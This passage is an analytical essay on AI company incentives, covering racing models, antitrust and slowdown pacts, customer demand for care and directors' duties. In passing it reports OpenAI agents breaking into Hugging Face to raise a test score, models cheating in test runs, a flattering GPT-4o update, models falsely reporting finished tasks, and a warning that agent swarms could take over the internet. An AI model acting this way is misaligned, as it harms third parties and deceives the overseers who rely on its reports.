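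Suppose most shareholders feel that way, the company doesn't pollute, and its shares are worth $100 million in total. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at $120 million. He announces that if he gets a majority, he will let the company pollute and force the remaining shareholders to sell at a price that values it at $110 million. A woman who owns a thousandth of the company dislikes his plans as well as him, but she makes more money by selling whether or not the bid succeeds. If it fails, she will have sold for $120,000 shares that she can buy back for $100,000. If it succeeds, she gets $120,000 by selling and $110,000 by refusing. Her shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she hardly feels responsible for the pollution. She sells, the others reason the same way, and the bidder makes $30 million, although most of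 them would have voted against him.

Nobody reverses the takeover, because the owners of a dirty company worth $150 million won't sell for less, and a buyer who cleaned it up would then own a company worth $100 million. Any rich idealist would prefer that someone else took the $50 million loss. A board that fears a takeover may also make its company dirty before any bidder appears.

Hart and Zingales say this kind of takeover market no longer exists in the United States. Court decisions in Delaware, where many large American companies register, make it very hard to pay holdouts much less than everyone else, and boards can in effect force a bidder to win a vote first. Shareholders who dislike pollution can then vote accordingly. Hart and Zingales think boards and fund managers are wrong to believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, and that this belief may cause drift to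 continue. Oxford Law Blogs' *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) quotes Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, saying in 2016, "We only have one responsibility as investors: to maximize return."

The takeover story fits the large AI developers badly. Nobody can buy control of Meta unless Zuckerberg agrees to sell, and OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly. Hart and Zingales's assumption about responsibility fits better. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarked that its new investors could not complain that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had failed to warn them. Amodei has said publicly that AI could help people make biological weapons and might even wipe out humanity, yet the share sale set a record. Hart and Zingales would not be surprised, because one small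 purchase has almost no effect on what the company does, so even a worried investor will pay full price.

### Staff and suppliers who own a share

OpenAI and Anthropic both designed their boards to resist pressure from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that they should have guarded against key employees and suppliers instead. A start-up rarely has enough cash to pay for scarce researchers and vast amounts of computing, so it offers researchers and suppliers a share of future profits. The chapter's term for these people and firms is "superstakeholders". An employee on a plain salary tends to prefer a cautious employer, because she could lose her job if a gamble fails, while a successful one mostly enriches other people. Owning shares makes the gamble much more attractive to her. Superstakeholders also have more leverage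 than ordinary investors, who can only sell their shares or complain, because the company can't operate if its researchers leave or its cloud supplier cuts off its servers.

The chapter's main case is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled the company fired Sam Altman. The board answered to no shareholders and had no duty to make a profit. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing and had promised them all jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left. The staff had a lot of money at stake, because outside investors who had been about to buy some of the employees' shares were pulling out. A sale went through the following February and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

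The chapter says it can only speculate about what drove these events. Employees may have thought that Altman was the better leader or that the board was incompetent, and they might have revolted even if they had owned no shares. The episode is good evidence that employees have power, but weak evidence of why they used it. Researchers could also use that power to promote caution, by threatening to leave a reckless employer.

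As one remedy, the chapter considers giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. This runs into the difficulty that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, since safety is hard to measure and whoever measured it would control everybody's pay. Such awards also tend to pay out after about three years, while some of the harm might take decades to appear. Another proposal is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon their mission. A start-up could use the money to pay its staff in cash, and anyone who led it away from the mission would see their own stake shrink. But few lenders care enough about the mission to accept a low return.

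### Whether AI firms are unusually long-sighted

The prices investors pay for AI companies are evidence against the view that these companies care only about the next quarter. Anthropic went public at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, soon after reporting an operating loss. Nearly all of that value depends on profits that investors expect years from now. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that even a trader who holds a share very briefly can gain from a company's long-term investment, by selling at a higher price before the investment pays off. News of a distant danger can also lower the price well before the danger arrives. A scandal that took 1% off Anthropic's value would cost its shareholders $15 billion, almost as much as the company's third-quarter revenue.

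Stein accepts part of this. When a start-up's future depends on a product that doesn't exist yet, current earnings reveal little about its prospects, so its managers have less reason to inflate them. He expected the pressure to inflate earnings to be stronger at mature companies. He also repeats a money manager's joke about analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." The joke may now apply to Anthropic, which made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

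Investors who ignore a young company's earnings often judge it by its growth instead. Aghion and Stein's model in *Growth versus Margins* (2008) shows how this can distort managers' decisions. When investors believe that a company is concentrating on growth, they treat its growth figures as the best guide to its managers' ability. Managers would look less able if growth slowed, so they keep pursuing it after it has stopped being the best use of their time. They then switch to cutting costs too late and too sharply. Amazon focused on growth for four years, while analysts paid almost no attention to its profit margins, and then almost entirely on cutting costs for just under two years.

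Aghion and Stein do not discuss safety, but it would probably suffer in both phases, because safety work costs money and delays the launches that produce growth. Investors in AI watch growth closely. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% in three months, and the headline on Nolan's account of the results was that growth had slowed.

A long view also does nothing to reduce harm that will never cost a company money, and it could even make the tutoring company more eager to keep its answer button. If the founder thinks that whoever signs up the most pupils now will dominate the market in 2036, the button is worth far more to her than this year's $40 million.

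## The view that competition forces firms to be careless

The founder who expects a single winner in 2036 wants growth but also fears other tutoring companies. Many people in AI think this fear explains more of the carelessness than greed or short-sightedness does. A firm that spends months on testing while its rivals launch may lose customers and researchers to them. Even a conscientious chief executive with patient shareholders would then have to hurry or be replaced by someone who will.

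### Why two firms both hurry

Suppose two developers, Ash and Birch, each have a new model ready. Each can be careful and test it for six months, or go fast and launch it now. The profits below are invented and are in billions of dollars, with Ash's listed first.

| | Birch is careful | Birch goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Ash goes fast** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Birch tests, Ash makes 8 by going fast and 6 by testing. If Birch goes fast, Ash makes 3 by going fast and 1 by testing. Ash makes 2 more by going fast either way, so it doesn't have to guess what Birch will do. Birch faces the same figures, so both firms go fast and make 3 each, when they could have made 6 each if both had tested. Promising each other to test wouldn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

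Suppose the government charges any firm that skips the tests 3. A firm that skips them then makes 5 if its rival tests and 0 if its rival doesn't, while a firm that tests still makes 6 or 1. Both firms test, so neither pays the charge, and each makes twice what it made before. Any charge above 2 would have the same effect, but it has to apply to both firms. If only Ash has to pay, Ash tests, Birch skips the tests, and Ash's profit falls from 3 to 1. So Ash has good reason to support a charge on both firms but oppose one that applies only to itself.

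Real developers release models every few months, and this repetition gives them a way to avoid carelessness. If Birch would respond to one rushed launch by rushing all its own from then on, Ash would gain 2 once by rushing and lose 3 in every later round. Ash does better by staying careful as long as it values the next round's profit at 40% or more of this round's. Most firms do, unless they think this round could be the last because the winner will pull too far ahead to catch. Ash might also rush if Birch couldn't tell. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

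### A race to build powerful AI first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a one-off race between *n* teams. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

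A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, the cut only adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster. Teams cut safety until the gain and the loss balance, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If the formula gives more than 1, they take every precaution.

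The table uses the model's formulas with a maximum skill of 2, so dropping all precautions makes up for half the gap between the least and most skilled teams possible.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

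Extra teams usually raise the risk because each has less chance of winning anyway, and so less to lose by gambling. But they lower it when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum skill of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only unskilled teams gamble and an unskilled team seldom beats four others.

Knowledge raises the risk because teams can see when a gamble would help them. A team that knows it is weak gives up safety for a chance of winning. When every team knows the others' skill, the leader has to guard against the team just behind, and its level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. At an enmity of 1, a leader only 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader 1 point ahead takes every precaution.

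These teams cannot make agreements. Firms that can make them would need to know about one another's work to check that everyone was complying, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

The bleak results also depend on only one firm being able to win. Anthropic and OpenAI both have huge sales, so a firm can come second in today's market and still do well. The model fits better if the first firm to build a vastly superior AI would leave the others with nothing, and a firm that believes this will take the risks whether or not it is right. The model also assumes that an accident ruins everyone. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which models the race differently, a firm that cuts corners moves faster but may lose its own winnings in an accident that leaves its rivals unharmed. That describes a scandal over leaked customer data better than an AI that escapes human control.

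People behave somewhat like the teams in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice immediately brought faster progress and more money, but also a growing risk to the player who made it, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Appetite for risk did not fully explain who chose it. Players also responded to what their opponents did and to the fear of falling behind. However, every group played under the same competitive rules, so the experiment could not compare behaviour with and without a race.

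Rivalry is also only part of the pressure to go fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes rivalry from two other causes, impatience and the fact that some of the danger falls on others. A tutoring company with no competitors would still profit from its answer button, because frustrated pupils could still cancel.

### The labs' own use of the argument

In 2026 the leading labs began to make this argument about themselves. Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model without assurance of adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). The company later said it would slow down or pause if other leading firms and governments accepted the same conditions, according to Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an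 IPO*. It argued, in a passage quoted by Dawn, that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation the company wanted.

OpenAI's leaders took a similar position. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international body with the power to slow the most advanced AI work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. By July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had also called in writing for regulation of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Later that month more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build a plan for a slowdown, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). SmarterX lists Amodei, Pachocki and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg among the signatories.

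The matter became more urgent that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a site for sharing models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever its rivals did. Limits on the speed of progress, however, would need the other companies in democratic countries to join, and eventually authoritarian governments too. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman agreed the same day and promised the same access, while Musk wrote "Dario is right".

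Six weeks later Anthropic filed its prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic commits to the evaluators but treats any slowdown as something the whole industry must do. He also thinks Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In September Amodei had written that developers should pursue this "very carefully, if at all".

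A firm in Ash's position could sincerely make both statements, because it would prefer that everyone slow down but would still hurry if others didn't. American securities law also requires companies to tell investors what could damage the business, including losing to a rival. But a firm that never intended to slow down could say the same things, so the statements alone don't show whether competition is a constraint or an excuse.

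### A constraint or an excuse

A firm that says "our rivals would do it anyway" is making two claims, either of which can be false. It is claiming that the harm would happen whatever it does, and that it would lose too much by holding back.

Grok fails the first test, because no major rival had connected its image editor to a public feed. The maker of the voice tool has a better case, because fraudsters could already use two other products. The leading labs fall somewhere between these cases. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, he accused it and OpenAI of racing each other and said neither was acting responsibly. Each company can cite competition from the other as its excuse. If each would stop when the other did, that excuse may hold for either company alone but not for the two together.

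OpenAI's conduct bears on the second claim, because it slowed down alone that summer. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced that it would slow the development of its next model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns. It released Astra on 3 September, and its revenue for the quarter still grew by almost half. The company could evidently withstand a delay of some weeks, though it might not withstand a delay of a year. It also had commercial reasons to look careful, because its agents had just broken into someone else's systems.

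A firm that is well ahead of its rivals has more room to be careful. Anthropic appears to recognise this in the weakened version of its pledge, which commits it to hold back dangerous AI only while it believes it has "a significant lead", wording that Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* attributes to Axios. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, the leader is safer when its lead is longer. The condition is weak because the company judges its own lead, often without knowing what its rivals have yet to release, so a nervous executive can always imagine that a competitor is close behind.

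Competition is also a poor excuse for skipping precautions that require money but little time. Anthropic has the cash to hire as many testers as it can find, and adding ten people to the reportedly tiny safety team working on Grok would not have made xAI lose the race.

Another test is how a firm responds to a proposed rule that would also bind its rivals. Ash and Birch each make 6 with the charge and 3 without it, so a firm that is really trapped should want the rule. The heads of all three labs say they want such a rule. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. Axios reports that OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require. A company can reasonably oppose a badly drafted bill, but each bill it opposes weakens its claim to be trapped.

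### The argument about China

Governments use the same reasoning about other countries. When asked in September to consider a slowdown, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. His position resembles the case in which only Ash pays the charge, because an American rule would make American firms careful and leave Chinese firms free to overtake them.

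Bessent's remark also implies an enmity close to 1, and the conclusion depends heavily on that figure. In the five-team race where nobody knows anyone's skill, halving enmity cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. People should accept some risk of losing the race if they fear a Chinese lead less than an AI that no government can control, but not if they think a Chinese victory would be just as bad.

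Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that a country serves its own interests by racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They argue that supporters of racing exaggerate the benefits of winning, and that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If American policy is partly why China is hurrying, people who say "they won't pause" are treating a result of that policy as a fixed fact. How far this is true depends on what Chinese leaders would do if the United States made a serious offer, and neither side of the argument can show that.

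Sarah Heck, Anthropic's policy chief, wants the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, which could give American firms a lead and therefore more time for testing. However, a chip ban would not require them to use the time that way. They could spend it racing one another, and Anthropic, as a leading American developer, would profit from the ban either way.

The argument is weakest when firms apply it to ordinary products. Competition with China is no reason for an American chatbot to edit photos of strangers to remove their clothes, or to give pupils the answers to their homework.

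### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Competition law gives the labs another reason not to act together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to improve products more slowly looks much like such an agreement. Amodei wrote in his essay that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

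On 18 September four consumers sued those three companies and SpaceX's AI business, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They allege an illegal agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they want triple damages and a court order to stop it. In their complaint, they cite no internal documents and do not claim that the companies' safety worries are fake. They would still have to prove, among other things, that public statements of this kind amount to an agreement.

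Firms that agree to limit competition for the sake of safety may still break antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, cheap work could endanger the public. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case as a reason to doubt that courts may weigh safety benefits against lost competition. Most of the other contributors thought existing law was enough to distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel, but wanted the authorities to give guidance. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

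Critics suspect that the labs are doing the same. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that saved the leading labs from an expensive race could also protect them from newcomers. But a pact can make the public safer and its members richer at once, so the labs' potential profit does not prove that their fears are false.

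The legal risk also depends on what the firms agree to do. A joint limit on how fast models improve is riskier than a shared method for testing whether a model can help hackers, because the limit restricts the main thing the firms compete on. A firm can still slow down by itself, as OpenAI did in August, since section 1 applies only to agreements. Rivals can also generally lobby together for a law that would bind them all.

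## The view that markets and customers reward care

Many people in the industry believe that customers already punish careless developers, which would make a law that binds every developer less urgent. A dental practice will cancel its subscription if its AI receptionist invents appointments, and the supplier must then fix the fault or lose other practices too. On this view, a firm that wants to make money has to take care, whether or not its managers are good people.

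### What customers will pay for

Anthropic is the industry's main example of customers rewarding care. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were businesses that cared a lot about a model not making facts up or behaving unpredictably. CIO Dive reported that he told an Amazon conference in Washington that the company did not see safety "as being in conflict with having the best model". A bank has reason to agree, since it will lose customers and face its regulator if its chatbot leaks account details. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn (2025) reports that Nick Johnston of Salesforce, which sells software to businesses, said its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought the model was more secure.

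Sales seem to support him. Figures that the two companies gave investors in 2025 put Anthropic's API revenue at $3.1 billion, ahead of $2.9 billion at the much larger OpenAI. But Kahn attributes Claude's success largely to better performance on work that businesses care about, especially coding. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some office features because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. When a model is both safer and more capable, its sales don't show which quality customers paid for. Google and xAI sell models that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's test runs, although buyers have had little time to react to those results.

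Amodei doesn't extend the argument to every market. He told Kahn that consumer companies tend to make money from people's attention through advertising, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. He also doesn't think commercial incentives are enough to make AI safe. In November 2025 he told 60 Minutes that AI needed more regulation and that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making the decisions (Rogelberg 2025).

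The best recent evidence on consumers concerns privacy. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each chose six times between two invented subscription plans whose prices and privacy features varied at random. From these choices, Zou calculated the monthly price increase that would cancel out each feature's appeal.

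| What the plan offered | Worth per month | Choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the company reads your conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on your conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| A better price | – | 38% |

These sums are large compared with a typical $20 subscription, but the plans were hypothetical, and only 18% of the users had ever paid for better privacy. Trust doesn't decide which assistant people use either. Among those who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, but 7% of all users mainly used Claude, while 58% mainly used ChatGPT.

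In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, and their average bid was close to its theoretical value. Few real labels can guarantee that much. The survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to pay for it, but among those willing to pay, trust had no clear link to the amount. The median offer was $8.99 a month for help with work and $2 for mental health and emotional support, where a careless answer can be dangerous. None of these studies tested whether people would pay extra for a model that refuses to help someone else commit fraud against others.

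### Faults that buyers cannot see

Even customers who want a careful product may not be able to recognise one. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show that when sellers know far more about quality than buyers do, good products can disappear from the market. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for bad cars.

Suppose a dentist would pay $12,000 a year for a thoroughly tested AI receptionist, which costs its maker $10,000 to supply. A careless version costs $4,000 to supply and is worth $6,000 to her, because she would have to correct its mistakes. If half the products on sale are careful and she can't tell which, an average one is worth $9,000 to her, so she won't pay more than that. The careful maker would lose $1,000 on each sale, so it leaves the market. The dentist ends up with a careless receptionist, although she and the careful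 maker could have shared a gain of $2,000.

Careful makers can survive in this market only if they supply at least two-thirds of the products, or if there is an inspection that the dentist trusts and that costs less than $2,000 per customer.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave when the quality of AI systems is hidden. In tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. With no information about quality, people used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little from experience. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. Participants who saw both measures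 avoided the poor systems almost entirely. But they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and this caution cost them about a fifth of what they could have earned.

Disclosure can help buyers considerably, at least when they want to judge a product's accuracy, which matters to them directly. Rare dangers are harder to convey through disclosure, and a firm that chooses what to publish has an incentive to pick its most flattering results.

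Large organisations can also misjudge what they buy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool from the health-software company Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal checks but missed two-thirds of cases once hospitals used it. Hospitals bought the tool despite having doctors and statisticians on staff, so a dentist has little chance of catching such a fault before she signs a contract.

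Customer demand does not protect people harmed by products they didn't buy, unless customers care about strangers. The sepsis patients had not chosen the tool, and the pensioners who lost money to cloned voices had never heard of the firm that made cloning easy, so neither group could take its business elsewhere. Sometimes the customer is paying for the harm itself, as with the nudify sites, and better information would only help him find a more effective product. Victims can still sue the firm, and investors may mark down its shares.

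### Doing what the user means

Another argument is that alignment research can be profitable even if customers don't care about safety, because much of it tries to make models do what people intend, and people pay for that. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers choose Claude because they trust it to follow instructions and get the job done. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human ratings to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Smaller models cost less to run, so developers have a strong financial reason to fund alignment research. Every leading developer now uses some version of training on human ratings.

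The argument that customers reward care works well when the person giving instructions means no harm. But people who bought FraudGPT also wanted a model that did what they meant. To stop such buyers, a developer has to train its model to refuse their requests, which makes it worthless to them and sometimes irritates honest customers whose requests look suspicious. Some valuable abilities are dangerous even when the user is honest. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that persistence makes a long-running model useful but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

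People also reward answers that merely please them. A man who shows a chatbot his business plan may give a higher rating to praise than to the news that he will run out of money by June. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* concedes that safety is often harder to measure, and so harder to improve, than abilities such as solving maths problems. Care was similarly hard to measure in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the builder. Commercial pressure should therefore most improve the parts of alignment that customers notice quickly. For example, customers may stay satisfied with a model that falsely reports finishing a task until somebody checks the work.

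This argument doesn't cover safety work that the firm has to pay for and customers don't notice. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, the company may expect investors to welcome safety work that attracts customers and worry about safety work that doesn't.

### Releasing products in stages

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse, and released it in parts over several months. OpenAI later said that it had then expected AGI to arrive in one leap, so people would have to prepare entirely in advance. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and believes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because it learns from using each system how to make the next one safe.

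Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines once in every 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations with it have only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. A limited release with 500,000 conversations would almost certainly expose it, though about five people would get the bad advice. If the firm instead released the chatbot to a billion users at once, and each had one conversation, about 10,000 people would get the bad advice. Releasing in stages also helps the firm financially, because customers pay while it learns.

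In 2026, limited use of a model inside OpenAI exposed failures that the company's tests had missed, and it paused access until it had built new tests and better monitoring. Employees were the model's first users, which is the most careful form of staged release. Critics of the company's 2025 statement worried about staged releases in which the public finds the faults. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calling OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, said the method works best when a firm releases models often and changes little each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be so alike.

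Miles Brundage, the former policy lead in Nolan's title, worked on the GPT-2 release. He said OpenAI had already released that model step by step and that its caution had nothing to do with expecting a sudden leap. He feared the company now treated concerns as alarmist unless there was "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". That matters because the company itself decides when it has learned enough from a stage, and moving to the next one usually brings in more money.

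The medicine example also assumes that somebody recognises the bad advice and reports it while few people are using the product. The tutoring company could test its answer button on a thousand families for a month and hear only thanks, because it may take years to notice that the children have learned less maths. If a model can help someone start an epidemic, the first fault may cause a disaster before the developer can learn from it. A firm that has let people download a model can't recall the copies. OpenAI accepts part of this. Its earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, says the balance of benefits and harms could shift enough that the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

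### Leaving adults to choose

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) argues for user choice and says OpenAI's internal phrase for this is "Treat our adult users like adults." He writes that by default ChatGPT should not flirt much or explain how to commit suicide, but that it should flirt with adults who ask for it and help a novelist write a scene in which a character kills himself.

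Economists use the term *revealed preference* for the idea that people's choices show what they value. If a woman talks to a companion app for two hours every evening, when she could be phoning her sister or watching television, an outsider needs a good reason to say she is wasting her time. She can also try a competitor, and Zou found that four in five users had tried a second assistant. Protecting her from her own choices would mean letting an executive decide how she should spend her evenings, and the people who most distrust AI executives have the most reason to oppose that.

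Altman says the principle doesn't cover harm to others, and for teenagers he puts safety ahead of freedom and privacy. He says OpenAI will apply the rules for teenagers when it can't tell whether a user is an adult.

But adults don't always endorse their own choices. Suppose the same woman tells her sister every morning that she wishes she had gone to bed at eleven. Her wish and her late night are both evidence of what she wants, but the company's usage figures record only the late night. The company could learn more by asking her at lunchtime how long she would like to talk that evening, and it could then help her stop on time. A firm that sincerely believes in user choice should be glad to offer this, even though it would lose some usage.

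A choice also reveals little if the person doesn't know what she is choosing. More than 80% of the users in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations. Those who did know used more protections, such as temporary chats and deleting their history, and knowing the policy predicted this about twice as strongly as an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. This is only a correlation, since people who protect their privacy may also be the ones who look up the policy. Still, a company can't treat continued use as consent to a practice that most of its users don't know about.

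### Institutions that slow AI down

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that protection comes less from developers' products than from the organisations that decide whether and how to use them. The researchers call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects on society more than the technology will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years.

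Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in some fields. If so, much of the harm from a careless release would depend on the hospital or bank that receives it. Someone who trusts markets might take this as good news and leave everything as it is.

Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions, including faster and more efficient drug testing, and they criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a careful developer can't protect the public from other developers' models. They therefore want other defences besides alignment, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. Markets tend to provide too little resilience. A phone company that pays to block cloned-voice calls also protects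 the customers of banks that paid nothing, so it will probably spend less than the protection is worth to everyone.

Their argument is much stronger for hospitals than for consumer apps. X's users were able to use Grok to undress strangers in images without anyone first having to approve a purchase or run a trial. Reforming an institution usually takes years, while developers release new models every few months. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended tasks, such as original research. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. If AI quickly catches up on open-ended tasks, institutions will have less time to adapt.

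## Does company law require directors to put profit first?

When neither customers nor cautious institutions reward a firm for being careful, it has to pay for that care out of its own profits. Many executives and many of their critics believe the law forbids this because directors must make as much money as possible for shareholders. If they were right, it would matter much less who ran an AI company, because a kind chief executive would have the same legal duty as a callous one.

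For the most part, company law does not require directors to put profit first. The directors of an American company are bound by the law of the state where it is registered, wherever its offices are. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, but they registered their commercial companies in Delaware, where judges have defined directors' duties to shareholders largely by deciding individual disputes.

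### What judges have made directors do

The most famous dispute over this question is *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). In 1916 Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company, stopped its special dividends although it held more than $50 million in cash. He wanted to build a huge new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and his testimony suggested he thought the company had already made too much money. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% and had started making cars themselves, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a company exists primarily for its shareholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But the judges said they were not business experts, and they let Ford build the plant and set the price of the cars.

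Lawyers still argue about how much the case proves. Lynn Stout, a law professor, wrote in 2008 that law schools should stop teaching it, because it was really about a majority owner mistreating minority owners. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, argued in 2015 that directors must treat shareholders' welfare as the goal, and may look after workers or neighbours only as a means to it.

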